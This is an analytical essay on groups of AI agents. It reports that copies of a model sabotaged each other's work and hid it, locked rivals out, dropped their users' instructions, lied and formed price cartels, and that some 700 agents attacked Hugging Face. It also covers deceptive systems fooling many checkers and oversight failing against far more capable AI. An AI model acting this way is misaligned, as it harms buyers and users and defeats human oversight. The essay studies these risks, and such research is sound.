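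The games were bad in every case, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players. Anthropic also tried prescribing teams for programming, art and testing, and appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference. A lead had helped some of the smaller teams in earlier experiments, but here the models seem to have lacked a sense of what makes a game enjoyable, and a leader with the same weakness would not fix that.

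### Which tasks gain from more agents

Searching for flaws suits a large group because one agent's failure doesn't spoil another's success. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a rare flaw. If 10,000 agents search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%.

The gain would be smaller if the agents all looked in the same places, as copies of one model might. When a product works only if every part does, the chance of success falls as more agents each add a part. If 80 agents each build one part and get it right 95% of the time, all the parts work less than 2% of the time. Testing and repair can improve these odds, but somebody has to coordinate that work.

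In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared single agents with small teams on six sets of tasks. They used nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and the software simply combined their answers. In the others, the agents discussed the task with each other, reported to an orchestrator, or did both. The table shows how the worst and best kinds of team scored relative to a single agent.

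| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Averaged over all tasks and teams, adding agents lowered performance by only 0.3%. The type of task mattered far more. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third studied operations. An orchestrator then combined their findings, which raised the success rate from 35% to 63%.

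Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the item. In a team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked the inventory, though neither job needed a separate agent. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the team put effort into messaging that could have gone into the task.

Teams were also less useful on tasks that a single agent could already do fairly well. Once a single agent's success rate passed about 45%, adding agents tended to lower performance, because there was less left to gain and the agents still had to coordinate. This finding held up best in the researchers' statistical checks. There was weaker evidence that teams were less useful when tasks involved many software tools.

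Coordination also took up more of the budget as teams grew. Kim and colleagues estimated the total number of reasoning turns as

2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

Under this formula, doubling the size of a large team multiplies the number of turns by about 3.3, whereas one would expect it only to double if each agent worked alone. The formula gives about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with the 7.2 a single agent needed in the experiments. The figure for ten agents is an extrapolation, because the main experiments used at most four.

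The researchers conclude that teams run into a hard limit beyond three or four agents. That conclusion depends on giving every arrangement the same total budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, so each new agent leaves the others fewer tokens for reasoning. This makes the comparison fair, but someone with a difficult problem and plenty of money can increase the budget along with the team. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

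*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar number for building web applications, with the tokens used per agent falling until there were about eight agents and then rising. This doesn't show that eight is the best team size, because token use doesn't measure the quality of the work. The title refers to a 1975 book in which the engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

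AI companies' advice to their customers is consistent with these results. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for developers, recommends several agents when work splits into independent, bounded tasks. It recommends a single agent when each step depends directly on the last, or when agents would compete over something they can all change. The four colleagues' computing budget is one such shared resource.

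### Runs with thousands of agents

In September 2026, OpenAI used a far larger group of agents to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a fluid starting at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents running at once. They took about 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours writing and checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

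The 10,000 agents formed almost 50 million pairs, but most pairs probably had little contact. The agents used about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. If each message went to a single agent, at least 94% of the pairs never exchanged one. OpenAI doesn't report whether agents could instead post messages for everyone to read.

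People also did much of the coordinating. OpenAI's researchers had some groups try to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down, and encouraged the groups to try a variety of approaches. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

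This run is consistent with the finding that small teams soon reach a limit, because OpenAI let the budget grow with the group. If all 130 billion tokens came from the 10,000 agents, each used an average of 13 million, compared with 4,800 for a whole team in the Google experiments. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars." The problem also favored large groups because a single success was enough and a computer could check it, so the agents didn't have to agree on who was right.

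OpenAI reports no attempt with a smaller group, so it is unclear whether 1,000 agents would have been enough. But the run shows that people can organize thousands of agents to do something extremely difficult. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described another large run, with the company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research. Thousands of agents worked in parallel on data from millions of brain cells, looking for connections that scientists could investigate.

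In both runs the agents worked on a common project and had no reason to hide information or take resources from each other. The runs are therefore good evidence about miscoordination in large groups but very weak evidence about conflict. Thousands of agents buying and selling for thousands of principals would face the problem of the common fund and would need a way to find out who had cheated.

Groups of AI systems could become very large. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, estimate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that better chips, more investment and more efficient algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. If this continued for ten years, there could be 10 billion copies of an AI system for every copy that can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. They caution that the number could be much smaller if newer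 systems each need more computing power, or if companies use most of the increase for research.

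## What changes when the agents are copies of one model

Ten billion copies of one AI system would act more alike than ten billion people, because the copies share everything they learned in training. They differ only in their instructions, their context and the randomness with which language models pick words, so copies in the same situation tend to do the same thing. People tend to spread out over the available choices because they differ in upbringing, knowledge and temperament.

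Anthropic repeatedly saw agents make the same choices in the experiments it published in August 2026. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents started work at the same time. Each could choose any name for its branch, a separate line of work on the code, and 18 chose the same one. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. But it still expects them to act much more alike than people would in the same situation.

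### How many independent judgments a group contains

When several engineers approve a bridge design, their agreement is reassuring because they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. Copies of one model are more likely to share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence. A formula from survey statistics can be used to estimate how much weaker.

Suppose *n* agents each estimate some quantity. Each agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The average of the estimates then has variance

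σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgments:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

For 45 agents with a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the effective number of independent agents is 45 / (1 + 44 × 0.2) = 45/9.8, or about 4.6. Adding agents helps less and less, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 in this case.

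| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 45 | 45 | 14.1 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

The last column is realistic for some models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70. Groups of 5 to 40 copies got 66% to 70% of the questions right, no better than the 70% that one copy got alone. Part of the cause seems to be training that teaches models to give the answers people prefer. In another small model, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

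Copies are also poor at catching each other's mistakes. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave 6,000 tasks to two copies of a Mistral model, which failed on 39% and 37% of them. If the failures had been independent, both copies would have failed on 15% of the tasks, but both failed on 36%. So both copies failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. The second copy worked from the first one's output, which may explain some of this, but the figure was still about 83% when the copies worked separately.

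### When choosing alike helps and when it hurts

Similarity helps when agents need to make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play each game once, without communicating, and told them only that the other players ran on the same model. In two-player games that reward matching choices, such as the stag hunt, copies often did better than the benchmark equilibrium. In games that reward different choices, several small models came close to the worst possible result. Two more advanced models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark in nearly every kind of two-player game, so copies can sometimes work out how to choose differently.

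People seem to find it easier than copies of one model to give different answers when rewarded for doing so. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) describes a comparison in which people and language models answered open-ended questions and were rewarded for giving either the same answer or different ones. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) report in *Crowded at the Frontier* that copies still agreed 27% of the time when rewarded for differing, compared with 4% for people.

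In a prisoner's dilemma, a copy might argue that its partner will choose whatever it chooses, so it should cooperate, because the only possible results are 3 each if both cooperate or 1 each if both defect. This argument is disputed because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Even if copies do choose alike, they may choose badly. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk and all settled on the same strategy, but then they all defected at once and their rewards collapsed. Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with an identical program, avoids this because its text fixes what it will do, but being copies of one language model doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate.

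Copies may also have conflicting goals. Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. The copies assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

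Shared resources are a particular problem for agents that think alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A more varied group might also have flooded the queue, since each agent gains by asking more often than the rest. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with such a group, so it is unclear how much the agents' similarity contributed.

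*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) compares AI agents with people in a traffic experiment. Each day, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on the chosen road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been emptier the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. Adding a warning that many drivers might switch to that road raised the average to 95 minutes, because nearly all the agents took the other road.

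With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, the trip on the crowded road took 95 minutes. A driver there could have cut this to 26 by switching alone, yet the agents stayed put for 100 rounds. Groups of 20 people who received the same warning remained close to an even split. Agents running on Claude Haiku and Gemini also became warier of the recommended road, but they didn't get stuck on the other one.

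Misconduct can also be correlated across copies. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson infers that when one copy starts to misbehave in a particular situation, others are likely to follow. But the agents also influenced each other, so the incident doesn't show how many would have misbehaved on their own.

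### Why competition may stop protecting buyers

Competition normally protects buyers because any seller can gain by charging less. Suppose four sellers buy a product for $10 and charge $15, and 100 buyers each choose the cheapest seller. If the sellers split the buyers evenly, each makes 25 × $5 = $125. A seller that cuts its price to $14.99 gets all 100 buyers and makes $499. The others have the same reason to undercut it, so the price falls towards $10.

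If the sellers meet repeatedly, they can sustain a high price by threatening to drop to $10 permanently after anyone cuts the price. The earlier condition for repeated play requires a weight on the future of at least (499 − 125)/499, or about 0.75. With *n* sellers, the minimum weight is about 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight, so high prices should be harder to sustain with more sellers.

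But the sellers also have to guess which high price the others will choose and how they would respond to a cut. This is easier for copies, since each can predict the others' choices from what it would do itself. Eight sellers that run on one model may in effect make the same pricing decision eight times, so that none undercuts the others.

Anthropic tested groups of three to eight sellers that all paid the same wholesale price and were each trying to maximize their own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Even without a direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the cent by watching a public listings board.

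Sellers can arrive at identical prices through either collusion or fierce competition, so Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, also measured profits. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. They ran on each provider's cheapest model, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. In the table, 0% is the profit from ordinary competition and 100% is the profit the sellers could earn by acting as a monopoly.

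| Sellers | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% |
| One of each | 2% |

The GPT sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that the sellers lost customers. In most of the Claude and Gemini markets, the sellers settled early on a high price and kept it.

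The law may not help much here. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes, and sellers that only watch each other's prices may never make one. Hammond and colleagues also warn that existing legislation may not cover some forms of collusion between AI systems.

### Mixed models, varied contexts and a shared forum

Using different models is the most obvious remedy, and it helps. In Begin and colleagues' experiments, mixing two model families raised the effective number of judgments in a group of ten from 1.4 to about 2.3. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that replacing the second copy with a different model reduced shared failures from 90% to between 74% and 79%. Whether the replacement came from another company made no reliable difference.

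Different models still make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The nine were worth only 2.2 independent judgments, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The problem may grow as models improve. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) compared trading decisions by seven models and found that the more capable ones deviated from the correct trade in more similar ways.

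A mix of different models is more useful when someone can recognize a good answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time. But at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. A mixed group is therefore promising for work like mathematical proof, where a computer can pick out the correct attempt, but less promising where the group has to vote.

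Mixing models is an unreliable way to prevent collusion. Excluding markets with an especially unstable GPT pair, the least collusive of Lee's mixed markets was the one with one seller of each kind, but it did not differ significantly from the single-model average after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini and Claude together captured more of the extra monopoly profit than either model did alone. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that when one seller ran on a large model and the other on a small one, they kept prices 21% above the competitive level, about the same as two equal sellers. The markup fell to 10% when one seller pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less market data. With five sellers it was only 3%, so the collusion that Anthropic saw among as many as eight is not inevitable.

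Giving copies different contexts is cheaper than buying several models. Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies different roles, such as skeptic and domain expert, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. But *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving copies different strategies for competition mathematics didn't solve the problem of shared errors. Different contexts helped more in the traffic experiment. Its 20 agents averaged 65 minutes per trip when five received the warning and the rest received numerical traffic reports, compared with 71 minutes when nobody received the warning and 95 when everyone did.

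Randomness could work too. If every driver tossed a coin, the average trip would take only 60.8 minutes. In a game where players win by choosing the less popular of two sides, Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number it could use to decide, but few choices followed the number. Software that made the random choice for the agents would avoid this problem.

Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on common rules, such as taking turns on a limited system. Whether this works depends on their instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate. A forum also makes judgments less independent if agents read each other's opinions before forming their own, and their tendency to follow a majority makes this worse. False information can then mislead all of them at once. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, AI traders brought prices closer to the true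 value when they had accurate information. When they all read the same misleading commentary, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline.

### What aids cooperation also aids collusion

Agents that can use a forum to agree to stop flooding a queue can also use it, as sellers, to agree to stop undercutting each other. In both cases, each agent gives up a private gain on the understanding that the others will too, but the sellers' agreement harms buyers. Making agents better at cooperating therefore won't by itself prevent collusion, and making them worse at it would bring back the flooded queue.

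Anderson also points out that agents trained to work under a coordinator may become too ready to follow a group, while agents trained to compete may learn to exploit others. Claude began lying and forming cartels in a simulated contest between vending businesses after Anthropic trained it to do business tasks and resist adversarial agents. Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, and the behavior disappeared.

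People can instead decide case by case which agents may communicate. Agents that share a queue could have a forum. An agent that checks another's work could run on a different model and give its verdict before seeing anyone else's. The decision is harder for agents that set prices, because the listings that let sellers match each other's prices also let buyers compare them.

Telling agents not to collude may not be enough either. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested simulated firms that could divide markets among themselves instead of competing. Public rules that the system enforced during trading reduced this collusion compared with either no rules or a prohibition in the prompt.

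## What changes when some agents are far more capable than others

A rule is harder to enforce against an agent that is much more capable than the enforcer. The difficulty comes from the gap between them, not from how capable either one is. Two chess grandmasters are as evenly matched as two beginners, but a grandmaster will nearly always beat a beginner. Similarly, AI agents might coordinate better with each other as they all improve, yet have less and less reason to deal fairly with agents or people who are far less capable.

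### When all the agents improve together

In the experiments Anthropic published in August 2026, the members of a group usually ran on the same model, so they had no capability gap between them. Comparing groups therefore gives some idea of what happens as every member improves.

In one experiment, three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. They had four hours and a single machine on which to install the result, so they couldn't all succeed. The agents sabotaged one another and tried to hide it, and in many runs one agent shut the others out. A truce, in which all three agreed on how to stop, ended 98% of the Mythos 5 runs. The agents often undid the damage, explained their conflicting instructions and asked a person to step in.

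That figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of these runs one agent won by force and only later gave up its victory. A truce also isn't always what the users wanted. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest. The agent writing in Rust, a language known for its speed, favored tests that looked neutral but that it would probably win. The losers then abandoned their users' instructions. The contest was a sensible way to end the conflict, but the agents chose it rather than the users.

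In the other experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts that all four agents knew favored the worse option, but some agents also had facts of their own that should have decided the choice for the better one. The agents discussed the choice and voted, 400 times with each model. A majority voted for the better option about 85% of the time in Mythos 5 groups, but only 17% to 36% of the time in groups running on the other models, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. A single agent that had all the facts almost always chose correctly, so the groups' errors came from how they shared and weighed the facts. Groups of people make the same mistake, talking mostly about what everyone already knows.

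Newer Claude models were also better at noticing lies. In one test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

Anthropic nevertheless concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence". One reason is that the skills that help an agent make peace also help it win. Anthropic's most capable models often locked out their rivals before negotiating, and could do so faster than weaker models. Another reason is that agents need skepticism to spot a liar but trust to listen to the one group member who knows something decisive, so making a model more skeptical in general would help with the first task and hurt the second. Anthropic thinks all its models understood in the abstract that sources have motives and that a consensus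 can be wrong, but they didn't reliably act on this without prompting.

The results are more favorable to capability than this conclusion suggests, since Mythos 5 did well on all three tests. But the models came from one company and differed in training as well as capability. Srinivasan and colleagues had also found that more capable Claude models didn't reliably form safer teams.

Comparisons across companies give even less reason to rely on capability. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to remove every reason not to help. Ten agents each held information that others needed for their tasks. Sending it carried no penalty, the sender kept its own copy, and the instructions told everyone to maximize the group's revenue. The researchers then automated one half of the job at a time to see where each model failed. The table shows scores for four of the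 eight models as a share of perfect play.

| Model | Agents do everything | Agents only answer requests and submit work | Agents only make requests and submit work |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

OpenAI's o3 was nearly perfect when software answered its requests, so it understood the task. But when o3 agents had to answer each other's requests, they did badly, and all of them were worse off as a result. The weaker o3-mini did better overall. Across the eight models, general capability had almost no correlation with the score (0.16), although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. A small bonus for sharing information helped the models that had been withholding it.

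*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The models did about equally well on coordination games, scoring between 0.62 and 0.85. But in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. The company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size or reasoning ability.

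Among Anthropic's models, the larger ones did tend to cooperate more, about 70% of the time compared with about 40% for the small Haiku models. Greater skill can also make cooperation more conditional. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games through the ninth round but never in the tenth and last, when nobody could punish it for defecting.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, give a more general reason for doubt. They call an AI "solipsistic" if its developers train it as if the world would not react to it. They imagine reservation systems that make phantom bookings so that their users always get a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and soon restaurants that are officially full have empty tables, even though every system works as intended.

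An agent that exploits other people's habits gives them a reason to change those habits, and a more capable agent gives them a stronger reason. Suppose a better booking system would raise its users' chance of getting a table by 3 percentage points if restaurants did nothing, but the restaurants' response lowers it by 4. If restaurants don't respond during training, the system will score higher there, even though its users will end up 1 point less likely to get a table.

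Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable AI would struggle to predict these reactions, because the others will react to its predictions too. It would have to predict their predictions of its predictions, and so on. They point to financial markets, where decades of better models have not produced reliable long-range forecasts, because traders act on any pattern they find.

This is a good argument against relying on prediction alone. But an agent that can talk doesn't have to predict everything, since it can propose an agreement, as the Mythos 5 agents did. The conclusion also depends partly on Trivedi and colleagues' definition of "cooperation" as the process by which a society settles on a good equilibrium. No single agent could have that property, however capable.

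### Why rough equality matters

None of this shows what happens when one side is much stronger. In *Of Justice* (1751), David Hume argued that people keep rules about property and promises because the rules are useful to them. He wrote that society "supposes a degree of equality", and imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone regret mistreating them. He thought people should treat these creatures gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice. The creatures would keep their possessions only as long as people allowed it.

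Hume thought that animals were in this position. He added that Europeans had been tempted to think themselves as superior to Native Americans as humans are to animals, and had abandoned all restraints of justice and even humanity. He also wrote that men were physically strong enough to keep women in subjection, but that women commonly won a share of society's rights through persuasion and charm. His condition therefore requires the weaker side to have some way to deter bad treatment or make good treatment attractive, but not to be equally strong or intelligent. The stronger side may also be wrong about how weak the other side is.

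A simple bargain makes the point more exact. Suppose two agents can produce 10 units by working together. Each has an outside option, which is what it would get without an agreement. If they agree, each receives the value of its outside option, and they share the remaining surplus equally. With outside options *a* and *b*, the first agent gets

*a* + (10 − *a* − *b*)/2.

| Outside options | Surplus | Result |
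|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 5 and 5 |
| 7 and 1 | 2 | 8 and 2 |
| 9 and 1 | 0 | Nothing to gain by agreeing |

In the second row, the weaker agent still gains by agreeing, but its share has fallen from 5 to 2 even though no one cheated. In the third row, the stronger agent has no reason to make or keep an agreement.

An agent's outside option, which is what it gets without an agreement, can include whatever it could take by force. Suppose the stronger agent could get 9 units by seizing everything useful, so it prefers that to an agreement worth 8. If the weaker agent can destroy 2 of those units during the seizure, the stronger agent's outside option falls to 7, and the agreement becomes more attractive. This ability to impose losses is roughly what Hume meant by making someone feel the effects of resentment.

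The same problem undermines repeated play. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation if the weight on the future is at least 0.5. Now suppose one agent is so capable that it gets 2.5 instead of 1 when both defect. Its required weight rises to

(5 − 3) / (5 − 2.5) = 0.8.

If the more capable agent gets 3 without the other's cooperation, the required weight is 1, so the other's threat to stop cooperating cannot restrain it if there is any chance that the game will end.

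A strong agent might still treat a weak one well because it cares about the weak one's interests. But that is alignment, or what Hume called humanity, rather than a result of bargaining. As the gap in capability widens, people would have to rely more on alignment.

### Stronger and weaker models in a market

The gaps between today's models are much smaller, and there is some evidence about how they affect bargaining. In Project Deal, the market where AI agents traded employees' belongings, Anthropic secretly ran four versions at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

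For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more than Haiku agents as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. The median price was $12. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

The employees hardly noticed, rating Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant a fair deal. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect, so a person with a weaker agent couldn't make up the difference with better instructions.

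The capability gap changed how the agents divided the gains but didn't stop them from trading. They could always decline an offer, and none could take the bicycle without trading for it. The buyers and sellers were colleagues trading things they could spare. Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained better.

Other experiments also found an advantage for stronger models. In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 earned $931 when it sold to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. But capability wasn't the only factor. Between two leading models, Gemini 3 Pro earned $843 as the seller and GPT-5.2 earned $711.

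Language models haven't always used their bargaining power well. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generation largely ignored their outside options and conceded more in a strong position than in a weak one. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents could describe what the other side wanted but didn't use that information consistently from one offer to the next. An agent without these weaknesses might gain much more than a few dollars from a less capable partner.

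### Whether people could govern a far more capable system

Courts and regulators can protect the weaker party to a bargain only if someone understands what the stronger party is doing. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government have always taken this understanding for granted. They assume what Rost calls cognitive comparability, that the minds of those who govern and those they govern are roughly alike.

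To test the assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with authority over one limited matter, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or replace it and must regularly renew its mandate. He also assumes that it is trying to do its job, so any failures would occur even in a system that is at least minimally aligned. He then applies six requirements that people usually place on powerful institutions.

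| Requirement | What it means | Rost's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can judge the reasons for decisions | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can examine, question and punish | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | Fails, and needs new theory |
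| Subsidiarity | It has power only where lower levels can't do the job | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Its failure doesn't bring down everything else | Fails, but better design might help |

Subsidiarity fails because the system would outperform human institutions at almost everything, so legislatures would keep giving it more work. Clear limits on its mandate, enforced by an independent body, might prevent this. Resilience fails because so much would depend on one system. Several systems that checked each other might be safer.

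Rost doesn't think better design can repair legitimacy or non-domination. Researchers may eventually learn to read a system's hidden reasoning, but that won't help if the reasoning is too difficult for any person to follow. Non-domination comes from a tradition in political philosophy that says people aren't free if someone else could interfere with them at will, however kind that someone is. People who kept their rights only because a superintelligent system chose to respect them would be in much the same position as Hume's creatures.

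Rost also explains why adding more safeguards may not help. Even when a central bank's reasoning is hard to follow, legislators can still question its officials and eventually replace them. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one bad decision in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss only one bad decision in a thousand. But if they all depend on the same experts, who misunderstand one bad decision in ten, all three miss one in ten. Rost expects safeguards to fail together like this when a system is far more capable than its overseers, because explanations, questions and penalties are of little use to people who can't judge its performance.

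Critics could say that Rost's standards, which come from democratic theory, exclude a ruler nobody can understand from the start. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so he hasn't rigged them to fail everything. A more serious difficulty is that he calls a gap "radical" once overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for the usual safeguards to work, so those safeguards fail almost by definition. He explains what people would lose at that point, but not how far away it is.

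### What people could still offer

An optimistic reply is that people could remain worth dealing with even if AI systems were better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or inspect 100 machines, while a person can write 1 report or inspect 5 machines. The AI gives up one report for each machine it inspects, while the person gives up only a fifth of a report.

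If the AI trades half a report for each inspection, the person can inspect 5 machines and receive 2.5 reports instead of writing 1. The AI gives up 2.5 reports for inspections that would have taken it as long as writing 5. Both gain, even though the AI is 20 times better at inspections and 100 times better at reports. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* makes the same argument about radiologists, who could concentrate on work that requires context while AI uses its computing time to read thousands of scans.

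However, the theory doesn't determine how the two sides will divide the gains, as Econlib acknowledges. Any price between a fifth of a report and a whole one would leave both better off. Near the bottom of that range, the person gains almost nothing. And if AIs produce so many reports that each is worth very little, even the highest price may not buy enough food.

The theory also compares trading with being left alone. *Comparative Advantage and AI* points out that this doesn't show the stronger side gains more by trading than by killing the other and taking what it has. The discussion there includes a dispute about how much European colonists traded with Native Americans. Even extensive trade wouldn't settle whether trading is better for the stronger side, since it can buy some things and seize others.

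Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that humans don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them, rather than because ants are weak or useless. She is responding to people who cite ants to dismiss the prospect of trading with advanced AI. Ants could clean the insides of pipes or chase other insects off crops, and she estimates that a colony of a million could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 worth of food a day. But people can't tell ants what to do or what they would get for it. If ants could understand an offer such as "leave the house and we'll put honey in the garden", both sides would benefit. Ants may also lack the memory and stable identity to keep a promise.

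The comparison with ants is misleading because AIs and people can talk to each other. But people may not always have something to offer, and Grace expects that they will at some point be less useful to AIs than ants could be to people. In the bargain over 10 units, communication lets the two sides find a surplus, but it can't create one if their outside options are already 9 and 1. Grace's argument is most reassuring about a period in which AIs are powerful but people can still do some things that AIs can't. She points out that becoming powerful and becoming better than people at everything needn't happen at the same time.

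### Many weaker checks

People might also keep control of a more capable system by checking it in many ways. Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors partly oversaw stronger models. Trivedi and colleagues add that a single system has no backup if its alignment is subtly wrong, whereas a varied group might include a system that detects the problem.

Suppose each checker has a 30% chance of catching a particular deception. If ten of them work independently, the chance that at least one catches it is

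1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

If a deceptive system is so capable that each independent checker has only a 1% chance of catching the deception, ten checkers will catch it less than 10% of the time, and a hundred will catch it only 63% of the time. Independence is also hard to preserve, because a capable deceiver can look for a trick that fools all the checkers at once, which is easier if they are copies of one model. Using other superintelligent systems as checkers would narrow the capability gap, but Yudkowsky expects such systems to cooperate with each other and leave people out.

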